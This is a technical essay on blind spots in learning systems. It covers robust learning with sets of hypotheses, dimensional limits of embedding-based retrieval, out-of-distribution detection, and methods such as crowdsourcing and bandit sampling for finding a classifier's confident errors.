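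Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows. A player sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, she gets 1 point only if she names the coin correctly. In the other, she gets half a point if the coin shows tails, whatever she says, but if it shows heads she gets 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". She doesn't know which world she is in and has no probabilities for them. Before the flip, her best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which guarantees an average of at least half a point in either world. Naming the coin correctly guarantees only a quarter. But if she sees heads and considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 point in one world and nothing in the other, so she no longer has a reason to keep to her plan. To stay consistent,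 she has to remember how much she would have earned in each world had the coin shown tails. The theory therefore attaches such amounts to the distributions in a set, which causes much of its mathematical difficulty.

The class of hypotheses must still contain a true one. This requirement is weaker than before, because a partial description is easier to get right than a complete one. Even the hypothesis "anything may happen" would meet it, but a gambler who held only that would never bet. A useful class needs hypotheses that are both true and informative. If the gambler's coin has a heads probability of 0.95, her range from 0.45 to 0.9 is as false as the single numbers were.

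Computation is a further obstacle. Appel and Kosoy prove how fast learning is possible in principle and leave aside whether a computer could do it in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, take up this question for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what follows. They measure *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and what it could have guaranteed itself had it known the true hypothesis from the start. For T rounds this is

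R = T · V − (expected total reward)

where V is the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis. They found an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like √T, so that four times as many rounds give about twice the total shortfall and half the shortfall per round. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A simpler version, which learns more slowly, shows how this can work without complete knowledge. For each option, the learner keeps a region of outcomes it considers possible, and it plays the option whose worst case within its region is best. After playing that option many times in a row, it averages the outcomes it saw and enlarges the region if the average lies outside. An adversary may withhold some kinds of outcome forever, in which case the learner never discovers them, but they never harm its results either.

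The fast algorithm works only when the reward and the constraints on average outcomes are linear and the options and outcomes form round balls. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient general method for solving them.

The grain of truth problem originally concerned learners that face one another. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. To do well against every strategy in the class, Alice may need a strategy outside it. If she uses one, Bob's assumption about her is false, however reasonable the class looked. Kosoy and Pathak consider it an open problem to find a broad and natural class that includes learners able to do well against every strategy in it. The partial solutions so far rely on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer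 questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

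## A search system whose vectors cannot return every set of documents

A search engine that compares vectors may be unable to return some sets of documents, whereas the gambler could always name either side of the coin, even when her beliefs were false.

Such an engine relies on an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a text into a *vector*, or *embedding*, which is a list of d numbers. The number d is the vector's *dimension*. The engine encodes every document in advance. When a query arrives, the engine encodes it too and computes the *dot product* of the query's vector with each document's vector by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. It returns the k documents with the highest dot products. Nearly all leading encoders scale their vectors to length 1, so the dot product is largest when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

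With d = 2, the documents and the query are points on a circle, and the engine returns the two documents closest to the query. Suppose four documents, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around the circle. Some queries return A and B, and others return B and C, C and D, or D and A. No query returns A and C, because B or D is always closer to the query than at least one of them, and the same reasoning rules out B and D. Moving the points only changes which two of the six pairs are missing. With a third number in each vector, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each pair has a query that returns it.

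### Fitting the queries into a ball

Weller, Boratko and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, proved a general limit of this kind in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). They asked how many dimensions an engine's vectors need for it to return every possible set of k documents out of n.

The proof requires some room for error. An engine returns a set with margin γ if some query scores every document in the set at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. Suppose an engine can do this for every set of k documents. Take two different sets, S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. If their vectors are v_i and v_j, then

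u_S · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 2γ

u_T · (v_j − v_i) ≥ 2γ

Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and the difference between two vectors of length 1 has length at most 2. So u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.

Now draw a ball of radius γ around each query. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so the number of small balls times γ^d is at most (1 + γ)^d. There is one small ball for each set. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k documents out of n, we get

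C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

For example, 100 documents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard for models in use, the right-hand side is 11^d. Since 11³ is 1,331 and 11⁴ is 14,641, the engine needs at least four dimensions. For a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

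### The role of precision

The bound weakens as the margin shrinks and disappears at a margin of zero. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents if precision is unlimited, though vectors of length 1 may need one more. They place the documents along a curve, giving document number t the vector (t, t², …, t^(2k)).

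The construction is easy to check for k = 1, where document t has the vector (t, t²). The query (6, −1) returns document 3. It gives document t a score of 6t − t², which equals 9 − (t − 3)² and so is largest when t is 3. Document 3 scores 9, documents 2 and 4 score 8, and all others score less. For a set of k documents, multiplying k such squares, one for each document, and expanding the product gives the 2k numbers of the query.

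So four dimensions are enough to return any pair, even from a million documents. But if the wanted pair is documents 999,998 and 1,000,000, both score about 10^24, and document 999,999 scores just 1 less. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which is too few to distinguish these scores. The single number that stored a whole dataset also relied on more digits than real machines keep.

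This classical result goes back to Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl in 1985, and it led Weller and colleagues to add a margin to their newer theorem in a revised paper. Their original bound, which had no margin, was correct, but it used a quantity that depends only on k, so it did not show that larger collections need more dimensions.

The counting proof also applies again when the numbers in the vectors are rounded. If a query vector has d numbers of b bits each, there are only 2^(bd) different queries, so the engine can return at most that many different sets. A million documents have about 2^1468 sets of 100. To be able to return them all, an engine would need at least 92 dimensions at 16 bits per number, or at least 368 at 4 bits. Okajima and Yoshida (2026), in *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?*, study this rounded case and derive a minimum number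 of dimensions.

Engineers round vectors to save space, which is called *quantization*. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) explains that rounding adds a small error to every score, and that a query keeps its top document if the gap between its two best scores is larger than the error. In tests on collections of up to 2.7 million passages, four of five encoders kept at least 98.8% of their success rate at 4 bits per number. At 2 bits, the losses grew with the size of the collection. Rounding the encoder itself can do more damage. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), only the network that encodes queries was made less precise, while the documents kept their full-precision vectors. The top result still changed for 18.9% to 53.6% of queries, depending on the dataset. The new top result is not always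 worse, but these figures suggest that many gaps between scores are narrow.

The margin also has an upper limit. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that when k is small compared with the number of documents, the gap between wanted and unwanted scores cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible for k above 25. The minimum of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 therefore assumes a margin that no engine could achieve. At the widest possible margin for sets of 100, about 0.05, the formula of Weller and colleagues gives a minimum of 335 dimensions. For sets of 1,000, using the widest possible margin lowers the minimum from 3,296 to about 1,900.

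Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that achieving the widest margin takes k · log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor that they leave open, where n is the number of documents in the collection and k is the number in the set to be returned. For a fixed k, the requirement grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so going from a million documents to a billion multiplies it by far less than a thousand. They present this as the reason vectors of about 1,000 numbers work so well on huge collections. The limit is mild for small k and becomes demanding only when a search engine must be able to return every large set.

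### Vectors fitted directly to the answers

The theorem gives a minimum number of dimensions, and a real system may need more. To find out how many more, Weller and colleagues removed the encoder and used an optimisation program to adjust the vectors directly, so language processing could not affect the result. They set k = 2, gave every pair of documents its own query vector, and started from random positions. They also gave the program all the right answers, so it only had to find positions that reproduced them. For each d, they added documents one at a time until the program could no longer get every pair right.

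| Dimensions | Documents at which the program reached its limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits the results closely. Extended to the dimensions of real embeddings, it gives a limit of about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings could not represent every combination of documents in web-scale search.

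That conclusion depends on extrapolating from 45 dimensions to more than 1,000. More seriously, the program failed beyond ten documents in four dimensions, even though the curve construction handles any number of documents there. The experiment required no margin, so geometry cannot explain the failure.

Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tried a different *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. With the original loss, InfoNCE, which compares the right documents for a query with all the others together, they found much the same limits as Weller and colleagues. With a sigmoid loss, which evaluates each pair of query and document separately, close to five dimensions were enough, almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement by fixing each query's vector at the average of its two documents' vectors and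 adjusting only the documents' vectors. The number of dimensions needed then grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of documents.

The estimate of 4 million documents therefore applies to one training method, and 1,024 dimensions can in principle hold far more. The estimate may still matter in practice, since Weller and colleagues report that developers of text encoders almost never use sigmoid losses because they have found that these losses perform worse.

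### Who likes apples?

Weller and colleagues also built a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents describes an invented person and lists fewer than 50 things that person likes. The test has 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The other 49,954 documents are distractors. A small version contains only those 46 people's documents.

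The table gives *recall*, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the first 2 or the first 100 results. The first six systems use one vector per document.

| System | Full test, first 2 | Full test, first 100 | Small test, first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
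| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that counts the words a query and a document share. One can think of it as using a vector with an entry for every word in the language, nearly all of them zero, so its dimension is very large. GTE-ModernColBERT stores a vector for each word or part of a word. It matches each piece of the query with the most similar piece of the document and adds up the scores.

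The researchers also tried a *reranker*, a model that reads the query and the documents together instead of comparing stored vectors. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small test at once, and it answered every query correctly. Reading whole documents is too slow for a large collection, so search engines usually pick candidates with a vector search and then sort them with a reranker. The reranker cannot recover a document that the vector search left out. On the full test, even the best single-vector system left more than 80% of the right documents out of its first 100 results.

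Keyword search has a blind spot for synonyms. When the researchers replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the single-vector systems. Qwen3 Embed's score fell by 38.9%.

### Reachable answers that the encoders miss

Longer vectors generally did better on LIMIT, but the scores may not directly demonstrate the theorem. Cutting Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 32, for instance, reduced its recall in the first 100 results from 18.9% to 0.1%, and Weller and colleagues caution that shortening the vectors harms any model whose developers did not train it for that. Longer vectors also help in less contrived settings. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks similar to the training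 task, performance keeps improving as vectors get longer, though by less and less.

Several results show that the vectors' dimension cannot be the main cause of the failures on LIMIT. The program that fitted vectors directly could handle 46 documents with 12 dimensions, whereas models with 4,096 dimensions failed on the small test. Weller and colleagues take this as a sign of other weaknesses in the models. They also trained an encoder on the 1,000 test queries, and with only 32 dimensions it placed 98.4% of the right documents in its first ten results. When they trained it on similar queries about other likes, it never got above 2.8%, even with 1,024 dimensions. Suitable vectors therefore exist, but the encoder had not learned to produce them for new queries.

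In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 20 datasets, most of them realistic. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all the datasets, they found vectors that achieved at least 95% recall. The encoders they tested rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. On LIMIT, an encoder from the Qwen3 family learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, although every right document had appeared in training. A multi-vector model with similar training found 99.8%.

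Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might narrow the gap, but they prove that it would be very hard to close in one artificial case. Each document in this case has a code made of bits, and each bit of the right code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from that bit's hidden list. (This is exclusive-or extended to many inputs.) A small network can compute the right query vector. But a learner that uses only averages over the training examples, as many common training methods roughly do, needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. A learner that can examine individual examples finds the hidden lists quickly by solving equations.

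The distractors probably matter too, since Promptriever's recall in the first two results drops from 54.3% on the small test to 3.0% on the full one. Reimers and Gurevych had already shown in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) that false matches become more likely as a collection grows and as vectors get shorter. Their engines sometimes returned strings of random letters. The error rates were far above the theoretical minimum, and they attributed the gap to encoders using only a small part of the available space.

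In the terms of the counting proof, most of what LIMIT exposed is a learned blind spot. This kind of search also has representational blind spots, even when the engine doesn't have to return every possible set. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes families of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank all the relevant documents first, while multi-vector systems of moderate size can do it. This is compatible with the 2k result, in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of relevant documents. On ANDOR, the paper's benchmark, further training improved the single-vector models only marginally and the multi-vector models substantially.

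### A theorem as a guide to testing

Ordinary benchmarks had not revealed the problem because they test so few of the possible answer sets. QUEST, a benchmark with unusually complex queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", has 325,000 documents and about 20 right answers per query. Those documents can form about 7 × 10^91 different sets of 20, and QUEST tests 3,357 of them. Judging which documents are relevant is expensive, so no benchmark of this type could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Developers can also tune their models to a popular benchmark's few queries. Qwen3 Embed had the highest score of the six single-vector systems on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, but came second to last on LIMIT.

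Because the theorem is about the number of combinations, it suggested a different approach. Weller and colleagues chose a few documents and tested nearly all their pairs, with queries so simple that nothing else should have made them difficult. They could not prove that this arrangement was the hardest possible and relied on intuition instead. The test found a large failure, so the theorem was a useful guide to where to look, even though later work traced most of the failure to a cause the theorem does not cover.

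The theorem doesn't identify which sets a given engine will miss. Weller and colleagues say that they cannot prove in advance which types of combination will fail, and that embedding models may handle some demanding tasks perfectly. They also have no bound for users who would accept a few mistakes. Measurement can provide part of this missing information. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) studies particular entities that existing search models tend to miss, and finds that these blind spots are regular enough for a small additional model to predict them.

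## Classifiers with a fixed list of categories

A classifier can give only the answers its builders list before training begins. If the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", no setting of the classifier's parameters will make it answer "fox". This limit is simpler than that of a search engine, whose missing answers come from the geometry of its vectors.

### From scores to probabilities

Most neural-network classifiers compute a score for each of their K labels and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*. If z_i is the score of label i, its probability is

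p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a photo of a fox scores 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit. The formula gives 93.6% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 1.7% for rabbit. If every score were 10 lower, the photo would match none of the labels well, but the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This step removes any sign that the photo is unlike all three animals. Bayes' rule loses the same information when it rescales probabilities to add up to 1, which is how the gambler became certain of a false hypothesis about her coin.

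The problem can be worse for inputs far from the training examples. In a linear classifier with no added constants, doubling every input number doubles every score. If there are only two labels and their scores differ by 3, the leading label gets a probability of 95.3%. Doubling the input raises this to 99.8%, and tripling it raises it to 99.99%. The classifier's *confidence*, the probability it gives its chosen label, can therefore be highest for the inputs least like the training examples.

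### White dogs, foxes and struggling students

A classifier can make confident errors even when no label is missing. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using training photos in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The inputs also describe noses, whiskers and eyes, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Such an error is an *unknown unknown*, whereas an error made with low confidence is a *known unknown*, because the low confidence serves as a warning.

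The white dog is a learned blind spot. "Dog" is on the list, and the inputs contain enough information to recognise one, so a different setting of the same memory would give the right answer. Adding white dogs to the training photos might be enough to produce that setting. A fox is a representational blind spot until someone adds a "fox" label. White dogs would be a representational blind spot too if the inputs recorded only colour, because a white dog and a white cat would then have the same description.

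Training data can also teach a classifier misleading associations. If most of the dogs in the training photos stand on grass, for example, the classifier may label a cat on grass "dog". *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these "misleading" associations from "missing" ones, such as the association between dogs and whiteness. Both are learned blind spots, but adding only photos of white dogs may not fix the problem with grass.

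*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of inadequate inputs. A university uses records of online activity to predict who will fail a mathematics course. Most earlier students already knew a lot of mathematics, so those who spent little time on the course videos tended to pass. A new student also spends little time on them, but because he is struggling. The model predicts that he will pass, so his teachers don't step in, and he fails. The records contain nothing about prior knowledge, so adding records from more students would not help the model distinguish him from students who watched little because they already knew the material.

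Such a model could even be *calibrated*, meaning that events it assigns probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. If 90% of the students with his pattern of activity pass, a prediction of 90% is right for the group, but the model still makes a confident error about one student in ten. To find those students in advance, the university would need a new measurement, such as a test at the start of term.

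Galici and colleagues also studied six real courses, using 45 weekly measures of each student's activity. The measures did not cover critical thinking or the habit of asking for help. In three of the courses, students prepared online and then did exercises in class, but the records covered only the online part. Their neural network often made predictions about these students with very high confidence, though its accuracy was not high.

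### Refusing to answer

The simplest remedy is a *reject option*, which lets the classifier decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label costs a dollar and passing a photo to a person costs 20 cents. The classifier should then decline whenever its highest probability is below 80%. This rule works well for a blurred photo that could be a dog or a cat. But the classifier still labels the fox, at 93.6%, because its probabilities are calculated on the assumption that one of the labels is right.

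Adding a label called "other" removes the assumption that every input belongs to a listed category, but the label needs training examples. A developer can collect photos of foxes and horses for it, and the classifier may still call a wolf a dog. The developer would have to anticipate what kinds of unlisted inputs will appear.

*Open-set recognition* aims to sort inputs into known categories and reject those that belong to none. One common approach measures how close an input is to the training examples of its predicted category. The system can then reject the fox for being far from every known animal, even though "dog" scores much higher than the other categories. Measuring closeness restores some of the information that softmax discards.

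Researchers call the broader problem *out-of-distribution detection*. A learner trains only on familiar inputs. In use, it receives both familiar inputs and outsiders, and must classify the familiar ones correctly and flag the rest. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random outsider, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC shows that a good threshold exists, but a working system must choose one without having seen the outsiders.

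### When a learner can detect outsiders

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 conference paper on when this task is possible. They call detection learnable if, as training examples accumulate, some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available detector at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if there is no limit on how outsiders may overlap with familiar inputs. A theory of detection must therefore restrict the situations it considers, although standard theories of classification need not.

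Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs and cats, and 10% of its training photos show huskies. In use, half of the photos will show unknown animals. If these are all foxes, the classifier should accept photos that look like huskies, since rejecting them would add errors on 5% of all photos. If they are all wolves that look exactly like huskies, it should reject such photos, since accepting them would produce errors on 50% of all photos and rejecting them on only 5%. The training photos are the same in both cases, so adding more photos of dogs and cats would not help determine which policy is right.

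Fang and colleagues found that detection can remain impossible even if no outsider ever looks exactly like a familiar input. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, they proved that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos of a given size meet this condition. But a detector could satisfy the guarantee by memorising every acceptable photo and rejecting all others, which would require an impractical amount of training data.

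Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this negative result and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They showed that detection is not learnable in general, even with no limit on the detector's model class and when the number of examples it needs can vary from one situation to another. They then looked for assumptions that would make it learnable.

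| Assumption about familiar inputs and outsiders | Learnable? | With a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
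| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex with its probability spread out | Yes | No |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Spread out" means the familiar inputs have a probability density, so they don't concentrate on single points or thin surfaces.

Their basic procedure accepts an input only if it could not be an outsider in any situation compatible with the training examples. Suppose each input is a single number, and outsiders are always more than 0.1 away from familiar inputs. A training example at 0.5 then shows that everything from 0.4 to 0.6 is safe to accept, and five well-placed examples cover the range from 0 to 1. The procedure never accepts an outsider, and its only error is to reject familiar inputs that no example has covered yet. Without the minimum distance, an outsider could be arbitrarily close to any example,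 so an example would not establish that nearby inputs are safe to accept.

Covering a region takes far more examples when each input has many numbers. The detector would need at least 5^10 examples, or about 9.8 million, to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Real photos probably occupy a much thinner region of the possible inputs, but the example shows that a detector can be learnable in principle and still need too much data.

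The number of possible situations is only part of the difficulty. In ordinary yes/no learning, a family of functions is learnable if its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri adapted the definition to familiar inputs and outsiders, and found a family of dimension 1 for which detecting outsiders is still not learnable.

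Practical detectors often do well on standard tests, and Garov and Chaudhuri think this may be because the test data have helpful properties such as a wide gap. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the outsiders differ clearly from the familiar images in both subject and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Each positive result depends on an assumption about the outsiders or the familiar inputs, and a learner that has never seen an outsider cannot check how far away the outsiders are.

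### Pictures with nearly the same code

Many detectors measure the distance between the codes a trained network gives to pictures, rather than between the pictures themselves. A detector may therefore measure only a small distance between two very different pictures if the network gives them nearly the same code.

Suppose an encoder turns colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into lists of 768 numbers. With 8 bits per pixel for each of three colours, a picture takes about 1.2 million bits. Its code takes only 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, so many possible pictures must share a code. This is mostly harmless, since a useful encoder should ignore random specks, but it does harm when people need to tell those pictures apart.

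*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) presents a test based on mergers of this kind in CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and that many systems have used to process images. A "CLIP-blind pair" is two pictures that look clearly different to a person but have very similar CLIP codes. The researchers selected 150 pairs, identified by eye a detail that CLIP did not capture in each, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. They asked six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, the 300 questions separately, and also tested people. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

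Suppose the two pictures in a pair call for opposite answers to the same question. A system that receives the same code for both pictures, and always responds to the same code in the same way, will get one of the two answers right, so it would score 50% on individual questions but zero on pairs. Someone guessing at random between the two answers would get a quarter of the pairs right.

If the codes are only nearly identical, a later stage of the system might still distinguish them. Suppose the two codes are 0.01 apart, and the later stage's score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The scores for the two pictures can then differ by at most 0.1, which would raise a probability of 50% to no more than 52.5%. Further training could make the later stage more sensitive to the difference, but possibly to noise as well. So a failure on a CLIP-blind pair could be a learned blind spot. It is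 a representational one if the encoder stays fixed and the codes are exactly the same.

The systems in this test date from 2023 and newer ones have overtaken them, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. A tester can still apply the method to any encoder, by finding pictures that the encoder merges and then asking how they differ.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

Random checks rarely turn up confident errors in a rare category. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, discusses a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages in each category, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hate speech page that it labeled harmless. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011)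 gives a rate for having online workers label adult websites: 2,500 sites in an hour for $12. At that rate, finding the one error would take about eight hours and cost about $96.

Another common method, checking the cases the classifier is least certain about, finds more errors but misses most of the confident ones. Asking workers for examples of a rare category didn't work well either, Ipeirotis explains, because after a while they sent in pages much like those already collected. The resulting classifier did very well on test data similar to its training data but failed with high confidence on pages unlike any in its training set.

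Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong, and had other people judge what the pages really contained. In the first version of this game, players had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added an immediate display of the classifier's answer. Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, which were easy to find but not what the researchers wanted. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages classified as harmless and one for the reverse, which let the system reject irrelevant submissions at once.

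The payment rule also changed. In the initial version, players received 1 cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. In the final version, the bonus depended on the classifier's confidence. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the player the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Players also received a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right with low confidence.

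For comparison, the researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and checked the same number of random pages from each. This *stratified* sample contains more uncertain cases than a plain random sample, and usually more errors. Checkers found errors in 9% of these pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for the adult-content classifier, compared with 27% and more than 25% of the pages that players submitted. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that players found, whereas it was only narrowly wrong in most of the errors from the stratified sample.

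These percentages somewhat overstate the players' success, because players could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page. The figures leave out the pages they tried and discarded, and the comparison does not count their time. The results also do not measure how often such errors occur on the web, which Ipeirotis listed as a question for later work. The difference in the kind of error is more informative than the percentages, because sampling uncertain cases more heavily would have raised the checkers' yield but found even fewer confident errors.

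The errors also formed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the pages that had fooled the old one, and it separated offensive pages from harmless ones quite accurately, which it could not have done if the pages were unrelated oddities. But a model trained on the players' finds did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and vice versa, so the two methods were finding errors in different areas. One pattern players discovered was pornography in several languages, and they kept submitting more examples of it. Ipeirotis proposed paying less for confident errors of a kind already known, to encourage players to look elsewhere.

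Ipeirotis reports that his team could not add the errors they had found to the existing classifier without making its overall performance worse. They could, however, train a separate model to recognise where the classifier was likely to be wrong, so that the company would know when to consult a person.

In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that people are good at this work because they can think of examples that the data lack, whereas a learning system operates as if its data were the whole world. At the time, he was applying the same approach to financial misconduct by having independent analysts invent schemes that nobody had yet caught. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a public competition with a similar aim, in which participants looked for examples that models misclassify with confidence.

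### An algorithm that chooses what people check

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a smaller role. Their algorithm selects which predictions to check, and a person only supplies the correct labels. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings or training data. It starts with unlabelled cases that the classifier has put in one important category, such as "cat", with a confidence above 65%. The person can check up to a fifth of them.

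The first step is to divide the pool into groups of cases with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of a certain kind of patch in a photo. Groups receive a lower penalty if they are compact, distinct from one another and easy to describe. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds a good one by repeatedly adding the description that covers the most remaining cases relative to its penalty.

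Next, the algorithm has to decide which group to sample from. This is a bandit problem, with each group as one option. An error earns 1 point, and each check costs up to 0.2 points, depending on how much work it takes. After trying every group once, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest value of

(average points so far) + √(2 · ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The second term favors groups the algorithm has rarely sampled. For example, suppose that after 20 checks overall, 10 checks in group A have found 6 errors and 4 checks in group B have found 2. Leaving costs aside, A's value is 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 and B's is 0.5 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the algorithm checks B next, even though a smaller share of its checks have found errors.

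The full algorithm also corrects for groups that are running out of unchecked cases. A person never checks the same case twice, so a small group full of errors may soon have no errors left. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to earlier results from a group as the group shrinks. If 50 cases remained at an earlier check and 25 remain now, that check counts half as much.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs. They created blind spots deliberately, such as by training on black dogs and on cats of other colours. Their grouping method concentrated the errors in fewer groups than random grouping did, lowering the entropy (a measure of how evenly the errors are spread) by 32% to 37%. Their bandit rule beat the alternatives on three of the four datasets and came a close second on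 the Amazon reviews. On the photos, the complete method also did better than checking cases at random, checking the least certain ones, and checking those least like the training data.

One group of photos contained mostly white chihuahuas, another white cats, and a third brown dogs. The algorithm soon checked fewer of the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training and mostly labelled correctly. It sampled the chihuahuas heavily until none were left and continued to find errors among the brown dogs.

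The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm could do better than blind search. White dogs meet this condition because their colour is visible in the photos, but the struggling student does not, because his records look just like those of students who pass. The search can use features that the classifier doesn't, so a team could add the results of a mathematics test.

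The search can also find a blind spot only if the pool of cases contains examples of it. If the pool includes foxes that the classifier has labelled "cat", a person can identify them as errors, and the search can then target others. Players in Beat the Machine can look for foxes outside any fixed pool.

### Finding more errors than confidence predicts

A confident prediction is not a promise, and a calibrated classifier should be wrong about one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that earlier searches gave credit for such errors even though the confidence score had already allowed for them. They propose dividing the number of errors found by the number expected:

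(errors found) / (sum of 1 − confidence over the cases checked)

A ratio of 1 means that the search found only what the classifier's own confidence implied.

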